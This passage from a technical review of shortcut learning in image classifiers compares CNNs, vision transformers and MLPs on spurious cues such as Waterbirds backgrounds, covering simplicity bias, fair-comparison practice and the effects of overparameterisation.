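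The researchers also tested the mechanism by changing the loss. Their method, spectral decoupling, penalises large scores instead of large weights, which keeps margins small and so preserves the influence of examples the network already classifies correctly. In one test, the network sorted handwritten digits into low and high. The digits' colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Standard training scored 23.7% on the test images and spectral decoupling 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on greyscale images. The penalised network had learned the digit shapes but also the colour, which it followed when the digits were removed.

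On CelebA, a ResNet-50 trained in the standard way had a worst-group accuracy of 40.4%. Training with a variant of the penalty raised this to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The architecture was the same, so it cannot have forced the network to neglect the other features. The gain required careful tuning, with two settings for each class on CelebA and access to the test environment for the coloured digits.

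### Predictivity and availability

Amplitude is one of several things that make a feature easy to use. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the training label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. They vary availability in their artificial data by amplifying a feature or by nesting it, which means passing it through layers of a random network that the classifier then has to undo.

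They measure bias against an ideal classifier. This baseline matters because an imperfect cue can still add information, and the best possible classifier for the training distribution would use it to some extent. They define

$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}},$$

where reliance is how closely the answers follow the shortcut minus how closely they follow the core feature. A bias of zero means that the model uses the shortcut exactly as much as its predictivity justifies. That is not the same as being safe to deploy, since even the optimal amount of reliance does harm where the cue stops predicting.

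In most of the experiments, the core feature was right 90% of the time, but MLPs relied more on a shortcut that was right only 85% of the time once it was amplified enough, for example by a factor of 64. With the data held fixed, deeper MLPs were more biased. Networks with ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero) or tanh units (which squash values into a fixed range) were more biased than networks with linear units, and a single non-linear hidden layer was enough to produce the bias. Trained linear models stayed close to the optimal classifier, as the calculation with exceptions would suggest.

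Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide networks with one hidden layer. Let $a_i$ be the amplitude of feature $i$, and let $\mu_i$ be the distance of each class average from zero in standard deviations, which increases with predictivity. A linear network has no availability bias. In a ReLU network, the direction of the bias is the sign of

$$(a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2)(a_1 - a_2),$$

with a positive sign meaning a bias towards the more available feature. What counts is therefore the product of amplitude and $\mu$. Predictivities of 85% and 90% correspond to $\mu$ of about 1.04 and 1.28, so the less predictive feature comes out ahead once its amplitude is more than 1.24 times the other's. This is a statement about direction and not size. The derivation uses several approximations, and the effect first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, so a real network might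 show no noticeable bias at that ratio.

The researchers treated area as a form of availability in images. They trained ResNet-18s on pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square whose colours predicted the class. The networks preferred the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive.

In one experiment on images from Waterbirds, the bird's predictivity stayed at 99% while the background's varied. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much more than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each raised that accuracy. Someone inspecting a new dataset could therefore look first for large or colourful cues, as well as those most correlated with the label.

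### Does the order of preference change with the architecture?

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) trains networks on images of simple shapes in which colour, scale, shape and orientation all predict the label equally well. The networks still prefer some cues to others. More of the possible weight settings produce solutions based on colour than solutions based on orientation, so training is more likely to find a colour solution. The paper explains this difference by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. A cue with a shorter program corresponds to more weight settings.

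Changing the architecture did not change that order in Shah and colleagues' experiments, though in principle it could, because the architecture determines which function each weight setting computes. Nearly the same small input changes fooled an MLP, a CNN and a GRU.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, add small attention-based networks to the comparison. They vary how often a texture matches the label during training, then test on images where texture and object conflict. When texture was highly predictive in a task with four shapes, a small CNN named the shape in 5.6% of conflict images and a small ViT in 3.8%. On textured digits, a small attention network did much better than a small CNN. When the texture had matched the label in a quarter of the early training images, the attention network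 named the digit in 95% of conflict images and the CNN in 63%. When the texture had always matched, the figures were 48% and 3%. Both designs got worse as the texture became more predictive, and neither was consistently more robust across the tasks.

Park and colleagues also froze the features of larger networks and fitted only a linear classifier on top, again varying how often texture matched the label. For the digits, they used ten sets of features, including those of ResNets, ConvNeXt, ViT, DINOv2 (a ViT trained without labels) and an open version of CLIP. For CIFAR-10 photographs overlaid with textures, they used seven. The table gives average results on the conflict images, in per cent.

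| Texture matches label when fitting | Digits: names object | Digits: names texture | Photographs: names object | Photographs: names texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 58.9 | 5.1 | 56.9 | 4.9 |
| 50% | 50.5 | 17.4 | 50.8 | 18.3 |
| 75% | 38.3 | 31.3 | 44.9 | 29.3 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 97.5 | 11.4 | 85.5 |

The averages show that the data used to fit the final layer can determine which cue a classifier relies on, even when the features stay the same. They do not rank architectures, because they combine very different networks and even raw pixels. Early training on uninformative textures also gave little lasting protection against reliance on texture. A small CNN and a ResNet-18 were first trained in full on photographs with such textures. When the cues conflicted, they named the object 30.5% of the time on average. One epoch (a full pass through the training data) with a perfectly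 predictive texture cut this to 4.7%.

### Activation functions, normalisation and residual connections

Comparing whole architectures rarely shows where a bias comes from because they differ in too many ways, so some researchers alter one component at a time. *Neural Redshift* (2024) studies untrained networks with random weights. Paren's *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports that *Neural Redshift* traces simplicity bias to components such as the activation function (the non-linear step in each unit), residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer normalisation (which rescales a layer's values to a standard size). A bias that exists before training cannot be due to gradient starvation, though training may strengthen it.

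In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an outer training procedure to learn an activation function for each task. On some tasks, the learned functions favoured more complex solutions and performed better than ReLU. On image classification, the best ones were nearly identical to ReLU and its smooth relative GELU. Vision CNNs and transformers mostly use one of these two, which may partly explain why they tend to prefer the same cues.

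Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, developed a measure of simplicity bias for large vision models. It is the ratio of a model's sensitivity to low spatial frequencies (gradual changes across the picture) to its sensitivity to high ones (fine detail). To test sensitivity, they gradually blended one frequency band of an image into another image and recorded how much the model's scores changed. They applied the measure to fine-tuned CLIP models, adjusting the ResNets by smoothing their activation function and the ViT by scaling its layer normalisation.

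| CLIP image encoder | Low-frequency sensitivity | High-frequency sensitivity | Ratio | Ratio after the strongest adjustment towards simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.28 | 2.06 | 1.59 | 2.42 |
| ResNet-101 | 4.24 | 7.45 | 0.57 | 1.34 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.64 | 0.83 | 3.18 | 3.31 |

Chang and colleagues conclude that the ViT has an inherently stronger simplicity bias than the ResNets. The ViT's ratio is twice that of ResNet-50, but ResNet-50's is nearly three times that of ResNet-101, which differs from it mainly in depth. With only three models, it is hard to attribute the ViT's higher ratio to attention. An older measure, based on overall sensitivity, gave ResNet-50 and the ViT almost the same score.

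A preference for low frequencies is also a poor guide to which cue a model will use on Waterbirds. It should make the model less dependent on fine texture, but a broad expanse of blue water is a low-frequency feature too.

### Low sensitivity in transformers

Research on transformers mostly defines simplicity differently, as low sensitivity in functions of bit strings. A function's sensitivity at a given string is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped on its own. Parity, which is whether the number of ones is odd, has the highest possible sensitivity because flipping any bit changes the output. A majority vote has zero sensitivity except where the vote is nearly tied. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) describes sensitivity as a counterpart of smoothness that is closely related to other measures of complexity,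 such as the depth of a decision tree.

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that transformers with random weights favour low sensitivity. With probability one, if the input is long enough, there are strings at which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. The bias persists after training in the paper's experiments. However, the theory also predicts that transformers are effectively unable to learn FIRST, a function that returns the first bit, but they learn it easily at practical input lengths. The theorem is therefore an unreliable guide to what a transformer can learn from inputs of ordinary length.

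The same bias can help or hurt when inputs are noisy. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) trains transformers on strings with randomly flipped bits, where the label depends on the original string. For several common functions, the transformers learn the true rule despite the noise. For others, the function that best predicts the label from the noisy bits is smoother than the true rule, and the transformers learn that function instead. LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, also fail on these functions, but they fail because they overfit the training data.

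Paren compares transformers with MLPs using features whose predictivity and availability he can set exactly. Each feature is a parity over a hidden half of $d$ bits, with some of the labels flipped. Flipping more labels lowers predictivity, and using more bits lowers availability. The transformers performed better with flipped labels, while the MLPs performed better with features that had more bits. Larger training sets widened both differences.

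In a test closer to shortcut learning, Paren combined five short features that were each right 60% of the time with one longer feature that was always right. With 8,000 training examples, both MLPs and transformers nearly always failed to learn the reliable feature if it was ten bits or longer, unless the weak features had only two bits. When he used fresh examples throughout training, the MLPs improved, but the transformers often did worse. On datasets with two features and at least 80,000 examples, however, both learned to use the better feature.

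The comparison does not isolate the effect of attention, because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP and only the transformer had dropout and weight decay. These two forms of regularisation could themselves explain its tolerance of noise. Paren presents the results as differences between two model families with their usual settings.

If low sensitivity carried over to images, a ViT's answer should depend little on any single patch. The ViT would then be less likely to rely on a small cue like the metal token in the hospital X-rays, but it could still rely on a background that fills dozens of patches.

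### Small patterns in MLPs and CNNs

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, tested small cues directly, but not in transformers. They added a pattern to a few training images from one class, then counted how often adding the same pattern to a test image raised the predicted probability of that class by more than ten percentage points. The patterns ranged from a small mark in one corner to noise across the whole picture. With the strongest noise pattern, networks learned the association from only one to three altered images among 50,000 or more.

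This also happens with natural cues. In each of nine trials, ten training photographs showed one class in a setting that appeared in no other training photographs, such as autumn scenery. In five of the trials, these photographs made a pretrained ResNet-50 significantly more likely to assign other objects in that setting to the class.

Patterns that changed the pixel values more produced stronger associations, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.98 across three datasets. This fits the account of amplitude and availability, and holds even when a cue is far too rare to help prediction.

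Architecture affected how readily networks learned to associate a small corner pattern with a label. MLPs learned the association from fewer than 100 altered images and a CNN needed somewhat more, while ResNets and VGG-16 did not learn it. Only the comparison between the MLPs and the CNN is fair, because the researchers trained both on the same greyscale images of digits and clothing but trained the ResNets and VGG-16 on colour photographs. The number of parameters does not explain why the MLPs were more susceptible than the CNN, since even the smallest MLP was more susceptible with about 204,000 parameters to the CNN's 312,000.

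Of the designs Yang and colleagues tested, MLPs were the least sensitive to missing pixels but the most susceptible to small patterns. MLPs still gave the correct class a probability of about 0.9 when the team blanked out half of the non-zero pixels. These results are evidence against the team's own suggestion that a network that reacts strongly to a few pixels will also pick up small patterns more easily.

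A more plausible explanation is that an MLP, unlike a CNN, does not share weights across positions, so it can connect one corner of the picture to a class without changing how it treats the rest. This is untested and would apply only to cues in a fixed position.

Yang and colleagues also found these associations hard to undo. After 70 more epochs of training on the same data without the altered images, they were about as strong as before. Weight decay and random noise added to the inputs during the original training weakened the associations, but no method they tried prevented them completely.

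### Where simplicity bias helps and where it misleads

A preference for simple functions is one reason networks generalise at all. Paren's networks learned 16-bit parity perfectly from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of all possible strings, although they could have memorised those examples and got the rest wrong. If the dominant feature in the training data is also reliable in use, gradient starvation helps by keeping a network from fitting weaker features that are mostly noise.

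Chang and colleagues found that the best amount of simplicity bias in CLIP models depended on the task. Models with a stronger bias did better on images from a different distribution than the fine-tuning data, while more complex models better resisted direct adversarial attacks. The researchers obtained both results by adjusting components of already trained networks, so a user can shift the bias to some extent without changing the architecture.

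Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, try to predict when a network will give up a simple shortcut. They treat learning as compression. To transmit the training labels to someone who already has the images, one could first describe a predictor and then list corrections to its predictions. The total cost for $N$ examples is

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

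where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor $p$, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label that its imperfect predictions cost. A shortcut has a small $L$ and a larger $D$. The core feature becomes the cheaper choice when

$$N > \frac{L_{\text{core}} - L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}} - D_{\text{core}}}.$$

In Waterbirds, a predictor that uses only the background, with the correct odds for each one, needs about 1,170 bits of corrections to recover the labels of the 4,795 training images. A bird detector that makes no errors would therefore give a shorter total description only if it takes fewer than 1,170 bits more to describe than a background detector. With ten times as many images in the same proportions, this limit would be about 11,700 bits.

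In this account, more data does not always help. If the most predictive solution is a complicated spurious one, simplicity bias keeps the network from learning it while data are scarce, but a larger dataset can lead the network to learn it. Marty and colleagues test this with images that carry watermarks from a bank of random patterns, which a network must memorise before it can use them. They report that networks trained on their artificial images changed features in the same order as an ideal compressor.

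Architecture also matters in their theory because the description length $L$ depends on what knowledge of the task is built into the learner. A design or pretrained starting point that gives birds a shorter description would reduce the amount of data needed for the learner to switch from the background to the bird.

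## Comparing convolutional networks with vision transformers

Some researchers have found ViTs more robust to spurious cues than CNNs, while others have found them less robust or about the same. Most of these researchers fine-tuned pretrained networks that other teams had released. Those networks differ in many ways besides architecture, and these other differences explain a large part of the disagreement.

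### The case for ViTs

In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) fine-tuned ViTs and CNNs of several sizes on Waterbirds. The CNNs were Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are modified ResNets. In a name such as R50x3, 50 is the number of layers and 3 is the width multiplier. For pretraining on the smaller ImageNet, they used DeiT, which has the same architecture as the ViT but is trained with stronger augmentation.

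They also measured consistency by pasting each of 11,788 birds onto both a water and a land background and counting how often a correct answer stayed the same when the background changed.

| Pretraining | Network | Weights (millions) | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 86 | 89.3 | 93.9 |
| Larger ImageNet | ViT-S/16 | 22 | 85.5 | 93.3 |
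| Larger ImageNet | ViT-Ti/16 | 6 | 71.7 | 77.6 |
| Larger ImageNet | BiT R50x3 | 211 | 80.5 | 92.9 |
| Larger ImageNet | BiT R101x1 | 43 | 77.5 | 92.2 |
| Larger ImageNet | BiT R50x1 | 24 | 75.1 | 88.9 |
| Smaller ImageNet | DeiT-B/16 | 86 | 44.6 | 71.9 |
| Smaller ImageNet | DeiT-S/16 | 22 | 46.7 | 74.3 |
| Smaller ImageNet | DeiT-Ti/16 | 6 | 41.8 | 71.1 |
| Smaller ImageNet | BiT R50x3 | 211 | 60.3 | 77.8 |
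| Smaller ImageNet | BiT R101x1 | 43 | 64.9 | 80.8 |
| Smaller ImageNet | BiT R50x1 | 24 | 63.5 | 78.7 |

After pretraining on the larger ImageNet, ViT-S beat a CNN of about the same size by 10 percentage points, and ViT-B beat a CNN with more than twice as many weights by 9. After pretraining on the smaller ImageNet, every transformer did worse than every CNN. Ghosal and colleagues concluded that ViTs are more robust than CNNs with enough pretraining data and less robust otherwise. They suggest that a CNN's built-in preference for local patterns helps most when pretraining is weak.

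The ViTs also did better on a version of CelebA in which the label is gray hair and 80% of the gray-haired people are men. The best ViT had a worst-group accuracy of 94.1% and the best CNN 89.8%.

Consistency tests reliance on the background more directly than worst-group accuracy does, and it shows a smaller advantage for the ViT. ViT-B and the largest BiT differ by 9 points in worst-group accuracy but only 1 point in consistency. Some of the ViT's lead in accuracy may therefore come from recognising birds better rather than from ignoring backgrounds. The consistency figures are probably too high for all the networks. The number of pairs equals the number of photographs in the collection from which Sagawa and colleagues took their birds, so the test probably includes the 4,795 birds in the training set.

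Ghosal and colleagues also fine-tuned the two families differently. ViT-B received 2,000 steps, the smaller ViTs 1,000 and the CNNs 500, with 512 images per step, or about 214, 107 and 53 epochs on the Waterbirds training set. The initial learning rate was 0.03 for the transformers and 0.003 for the CNNs. When they tracked ViT-S during fine-tuning, its average test accuracy stopped rising after 30 epochs, but its accuracy on the minority images kept rising until about epoch 50. They report no such test for a CNN, so the CNNs might have improved with more training, although the CNNs had already fitted every training image.

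### A CNN that matches the ViT

Izmailov and colleagues replied with one counterexample, a ConvNeXt-Large pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet and then on the smaller one. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% on Waterbirds, compared with the 89.3% that Ghosal and colleagues had reported for ViT-B. ConvNeXt is a CNN that uses several design choices from transformers but no attention. Across 78 models on Waterbirds, Izmailov and colleagues saw no qualitative difference between CNNs and vision transformers.

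A high score on Waterbirds therefore doesn't require attention. The comparison doesn't show that the two designs are equally robust at the same size, because ConvNeXt-Large has about 200 million weights, more than twice as many as ViT-B. The two scores also come from different teams that used different fine-tuning settings.

### How the reversal disappeared

The journal version of the same study, Ghosal and Li (2023), covers more architectures and replaces DeiT with DeiT-III, which has nearly the same design but a newer training recipe. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, in per cent, for networks with 22 to 28 million weights. The ViT-S and DeiT-S results are those from 2022.

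| Network | Family | Larger ImageNet | Smaller ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | transformer | 85.5 | – |
| DeiT-S/16 | transformer | – | 46.7 |
| DeiT-III-Small | transformer | 76.2 | 65.1 |
| Swin-Tiny | transformer | 78.5 | 50.7 |
| RVT-Small | transformer | – | 67.8 |
| PVT-Small | transformer | – | 49.2 |
| BiT R50x1 | CNN | 75.1 | 63.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T | CNN | 69.6 | 63.2 |

When pretrained on the smaller ImageNet, DeiT-III-Small scores 18 points higher than DeiT-S and slightly higher than both CNNs. The transformers' deficit in 2022 was therefore largely due to one training recipe. Ghosal and Li no longer conclude that transformers are worse than CNNs after limited pretraining, and find instead that both have limited robustness.

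The transformers' advantage after pretraining on the larger ImageNet also depends on the training recipe. ViT-S and DeiT-III-Small have nearly the same design, but ViT-S beats BiT R50x1 by 10 points and DeiT-III-Small beats it by 1. Swin-Tiny beats ConvNeXt-T by 9 points with the larger ImageNet and loses to it by 12 with the smaller one.

The CelebA results are also less stable than they look. For BiT R50x1 pretrained on the smaller ImageNet, worst-group accuracy is 90.9% in the 2022 version and 83.1% in the journal version. This 7.8-point drop is larger than the gap of about 4 points between the best ViT and the best CNN.

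Ghosal and Li also varied the augmentation during fine-tuning. Their results show why using the same training recipe for two architectures doesn't make a comparison fair. Both networks in the next table were pretrained on the larger ImageNet, and the figures are again worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Augmentation added in fine-tuning | DeiT-III-Small | BiT R50x1 | Transformer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
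| None (default settings) | 76.2 | 75.1 | 1 |
| RandAugment (random colour and geometric changes) | 81.2 | 78.7 | 2 |
| Mixup (blends two images) | 79.6 | 62.8 | 17 |
| CutMix (pastes in part of another image) | 77.6 | 40.8 | 37 |
| Random erasing (blanks out a rectangle) | 72.5 | 75.9 | −3 |

The transformer leads the CNN by 37 points when both are fine-tuned with CutMix, but trails it by 3 when both are fine-tuned with random erasing. Mixup and CutMix don't hurt DeiT-III, perhaps because its pretraining recipe includes them. The choice of augmentation changes the gap by far more than most published differences between the families.

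### Does attention explain the advantage?

Ghosal and colleagues attribute the ViT's robustness to attention. They multiplied the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each patch of an image drew on the others. In ViT-B, patches across the image drew most on a few patches showing the beak, claws or plumage, even when the bird was a waterbird on land.

This pattern describes how a working network behaves but does not explain why it works. ViT-Ti has the same kind of attention, yet its patches drew mostly on the background when the bird was in the wrong setting. The journal version shows the same failure in a BiT network, using a method that highlights the regions behind a CNN's answer. In these examples, networks of both families focus on the background when they rely on it.

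In a second test, the researchers prevented patches from attending beyond a set distance. ViT-B's worst-group accuracy fell steadily as they reduced this distance, and at two patches the model misclassified every image in the smallest group. They concluded that global attention is crucial to the model's robustness. But they imposed the limit only at test time, on a network that had learned to use long-range attention, so accuracy would probably have fallen even if the robustness came from something else. A better test would be to fine-tune a network with the limit in place.

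Swin comes close to providing such a test, since it computes attention only within small windows that shift from layer to layer. After pretraining on the larger ImageNet, Swin-Base reached 87.5% in the journal version, close to the 89.3% of the similarly sized ViT-B. A high score evidently doesn't require unrestricted attention in every layer. The journal version leaves out the test with limited attention.

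Ghosal and Li also froze the pretrained features and fitted only a linear classifier on the ordinary Waterbirds training set. ViT-S's worst-group accuracy fell to 35.9%, while BiT R50x1 scored 62.1%. ViT-B and the largest BiT tied at 68.3%. The ViTs' advantage therefore arises during fine-tuning, because a linear classifier can't get it from the pretrained features. ViT-S may have scored low partly because it passes only 384 features to its final layer. BiT R50x1 passes 2,048, which makes it easier for a linear classifier to fit the exceptions. Even on the training images, the ViT-S classifier got only 39% of its worst group right, compared with 98% for the BiT classifier.

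Another explanation in both versions is that ViTs learn more from the few images that contradict the cue. When the researchers removed 90% of the waterbirds on land, leaving about five, BiT R50x1 came close to random guessing on its worst group, while ViT-S declined less. DeiT-III-Small had less of this advantage. With the whole training set cut to a quarter, it scored 63.7% and BiT R50x1 scored 63.1%. With a tenth of the set, the scores were 54.9% and 49.3%.

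### Eight networks of similar size

Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025) made a closer comparison in *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, a study of privacy attacks. They compared four CNNs and four transformers, each with 21.6 to 27.8 million weights and pretrained on the smaller ImageNet. For each network, they searched the same grid of four learning rates and three weight-decay values, picked the best setting on validation data, and averaged the results over 16 seeds (runs with different random choices).

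| Network | Family | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (%) | Best learning rate | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 34.4 ± 0.4 | 0.001 | 100 |
| BiT-S | CNN | 42.4 ± 0.9 | 0.0001 | 10 |
| ConvNeXt-T | CNN | 47.7 ± 1.0 | 0.001 | 10 |
| ConvNeXtV2-T | CNN | 51.9 ± 1.4 | 0.001 | 5 |
| ViT-S | transformer | 43.7 ± 0.6 | 0.0001 | 10 |
| DeiT-III-S | transformer | 51.5 ± 0.5 | 0.0001 | 10 |
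| Swin-T | transformer | 52.1 ± 1.3 | 0.001 | 10 |
| Hiera-T | transformer | 43.6 ± 0.8 | 0.0001 | 20 |

Knowing whether a network is a CNN or a transformer helps little in predicting its score. The best CNN and the best transformer differ by 0.2 points, much less than the uncertainty in either score, while scores vary by up to 17 points among the CNNs and up to 8 among the transformers. The CNNs average 44% and the transformers 48%, but without ResNet-50 the CNN average rises to 47%. On CelebA, the four networks tested all scored between 42.7% and 44.8%.

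Zhang and colleagues conclude that newer designs mitigate spurious correlations better than older ones. The ranking of the CNNs fits this, but Hiera-T is among the newest of the eight networks and scores no better than ViT-S. Training recipes also changed over the same years, and ViT-S and DeiT-III-S, which share an architecture but differ in recipe, score 8 points apart. The study matches the networks' size and pretraining images but not their pretraining methods. For example, ConvNeXtV2 and Hiera learned partly by reconstructing hidden parts of images.

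The scores are low for Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues obtained 68.9% with a ResNet-50 and ordinary training, twice the figure here. Several features of the study could account for this:

- Each network trained on a random half of the data, which the privacy attack requires. That left 2,397 images, of which 28 were waterbirds on land.
- The researchers stopped training before a network fitted all its training images, because overfitting would have made the attack too easy. In their main ResNet-50 runs, the network got only about half of the worst group right even in training.
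- The ResNet-50's weight decay was 100 times the value that Izmailov and colleagues used, which could also have kept it from fitting the exceptions.

The smaller training set is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When Ghosal and Li cut the data to a quarter but let the networks fit every image, DeiT-III-Small and BiT R50x1 lost only about 12 points, though those networks had more pretraining. On CelebA, half the data still includes 693 blond men, and the ResNet-50 trained on it scored 42.7%, close to the 44.0% that Izmailov and colleagues got with the full set. Most likely, the training data had very few exceptions to the spurious cue, and training ended before the networks had learned them.

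The low scores affect the comparison because the networks probably did not all lose the same amount. Swin-T is ahead of ConvNeXt-T by 4 points in this study but behind it by 12 in the corresponding results of Ghosal and Li. Swin-T also did slightly better with half the data in this study (52.1%) than with all of it in Ghosal and Li's (50.7%), which suggests that their settings did not suit it.

The lowest learning rate in the grid search, 0.0001, was the best value for three of the four transformers and one CNN. An even lower rate might have worked better for them, so the study could understate how well those transformers can perform.

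Zhang and colleagues also question Ghosal and Li's evaluation, but they do so by comparing scores for two different models. Their tuning gave DeiT-III-S a score of 51.5%, almost 5 points above the 46.7% that Ghosal and Li published for the original DeiT-S. For DeiT-III-Small with the same pretraining data, Ghosal and Li published a much higher score, 65.1%. Zhang and colleagues' stronger objection is to the choice of networks. The BiT models were pretrained with a plain recipe and DeiT with an elaborate one, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the recipe from that of the architecture.

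### Two results that favour CNNs

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) built *Spawrious*, a benchmark of 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds in six settings, such as jungle, desert and snow. They made the pictures with an image generator and used a captioning model to discard those without a visible dog. Each breed has the same number of images, so a correction method gains nothing by balancing the classes.

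In the one-to-one version, each breed appears against its own background in 97% of the images in one part of the training data and 87% in another. The test set pairs the breeds with different backgrounds. In the hardest variant, for instance, bulldogs appear mostly in the jungle during training but on mountains in the test, and mountains were the usual background for dachshunds in training. In the many-to-many version, each pair of breeds shares two backgrounds in training, and the two pairs swap backgrounds in the test. During training, the background therefore narrows the choice to two breeds, and a network needs the dog itself to decide between them.

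After standard training, a ResNet-50 scored between 71% and 77% on the one-to-one tests and between 53% and 84% on the many-to-many tests, compared with 98% to 99% on new images with the training backgrounds. Lynch and colleagues also tried a ViT, but it performed so poorly that they concentrated on the ResNet-50. The ViT's poor performance is evidence against a general advantage for ViTs, but weak evidence that CNNs have the better design, because the study was meant to compare training methods, not matched architectures.

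Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, compared MLPs, CNNs and ViTs on four sets of small images: handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and the CIFAR-10 photographs. They added a 4-by-4-pixel white square to every training image, and its position indicated the class. When they tested the models on images without the square instead of with it, ViTs lost the most accuracy and CNNs the least, with MLPs in between. Higher learning rates and longer training made this drop in accuracy larger.

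The low sensitivity of transformers on bit strings would suggest the opposite result for such a small cue. A plausible explanation is that the square looks the same in every class, so only its position is informative, and a CNN's design makes position hard to use. The experiment may show a real effect of architecture that applies to cues defined by position but not to a background of water.

The loss of accuracy when the square is removed also depends on how well each network classifies images in general, not only on how much it relies on the square. Suppose a ViT trained on unaltered CIFAR-10 images would get 70% right and a CNN 90%. If both scored 100% with the square, and it didn't stop either from learning the objects, removing it would lower the ViT's accuracy by 30 points and the CNN's by 10. The paper does not state whether the ViTs were pretrained, but its description suggests that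 they learned from scratch, which usually puts ViTs at a disadvantage on small datasets. Suhail and Sethi report no networks trained without the square, and they don't give network sizes or the number of seeds.

Neither family has an advantage in worst-group accuracy when trained from scratch on Waterbirds. Ghosal and Li found that ViTs and BiT models without pretraining fitted every training image but had a worst-group accuracy of 0.1% or less.

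### How to run a fair comparison

These studies suggest a procedure for anyone who has to choose between two designs.

1. **Match the pretraining images and the number of weights.** Where matched recipes aren't available, include two versions of one architecture with different recipes, such as ViT-S and DeiT-III-S. The gap between them, 8 or 9 points on Waterbirds, is a yardstick for the gap between designs. If the order of two networks changes with the pretraining set, as it does for Swin-Tiny and ConvNeXt-T, the result belongs to the combination of design and pretraining.

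2. **Give each network the same tuning budget, not the same settings.** The search should cover learning rate, weight decay, augmentation and training length, and the images should have the same resolution. A best value at the edge of the range means that the range was too narrow. Another warning sign is a network that scores below its own published result, or does no better with all the data than another team got with half.

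3. **Fix the rule for choosing a checkpoint in advance.** A checkpoint is the saved state of a network at one point in training. Stopping when average accuracy levels off penalises networks that learn the exceptions late, as ViT-S did. Choosing by worst-group accuracy avoids this but requires group labels, and with 133 validation images in a group, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 3.5 points. Reporting worst-group accuracy on the training set as well helps to identify a network that stopped too early. If one network gets half of those images right and another gets all of them, they are at different stages of training.

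4. **Choose the number of seeds from the difference that matters.** Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ the difference to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each network needs about

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs. ViT-B's worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of about 2 points over the three runs of Ghosal and colleagues. At that level, a difference of 2 points requires 16 seeds per network. Three seeds are roughly enough for a difference of 5 points, although the formula is optimistic for so few runs. With too few seeds, the ranking changes when someone repeats the experiment. More seeds do not remove the error that comes from a small test group.

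5. **Train each network once without the cue.** Its accuracy on the core task then serves as a baseline. If one network is already 20 points behind on unaltered data, a similar gap after removing the cue is not evidence of greater reliance on it.

6. **Test the kind of cue expected in use.** For a hospital worried about metal tokens on its scans, a ranking from Waterbirds is a poor substitute for a test on scans with and without tokens.

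## Whether a larger network relies more on the spurious cue

Studies have found that larger networks do worse, better, or about the same on minority groups. The result depends mainly on which part of the network grows, how the training procedure treats rare examples, and whether the network can fit every training example.

### An experiment in which larger models did worse

The best-known evidence of harm comes from Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. An overparameterised model has more capacity than it needs to fit every training example. The researchers did not use standard training for their main result. They minimised a reweighted loss,

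$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\hat p_{g_i}}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $\hat p_{g_i}$ is the share of the training set that belongs to the same group as example $i$. Each group then contributes equally to the loss. On Waterbirds, one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. The method requires a group label for every training image.

The CelebA models were small ten-layer ResNets of varying width. The Waterbirds models all used the same fixed, pretrained ResNet-18 and differed only in the classifier on top of it. Each classifier was a logistic regression on between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of the ResNet's features, with negative values set to zero. The table gives worst-group error in per cent (100 minus worst-group accuracy).

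| Dataset | Model | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Narrowest ResNet | 12.4 | 25.6 |
| CelebA | Wide ResNets that fit every training image | 0 | rises above 60 |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7 | 26.6 |
| Waterbirds | Models that fit every training image | 0 | 42.4 at best |

Average test error fell as models got larger on both datasets, so someone choosing a model by average accuracy would have picked one that did badly on the worst group.

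Under standard training, without reweighting, worst-group error was high even for small models, at above 50% for every size on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds. The experiment therefore shows that a larger model can lose the benefit of reweighting, but not that size makes standard training worse.

### Why a large model might memorise the exceptions

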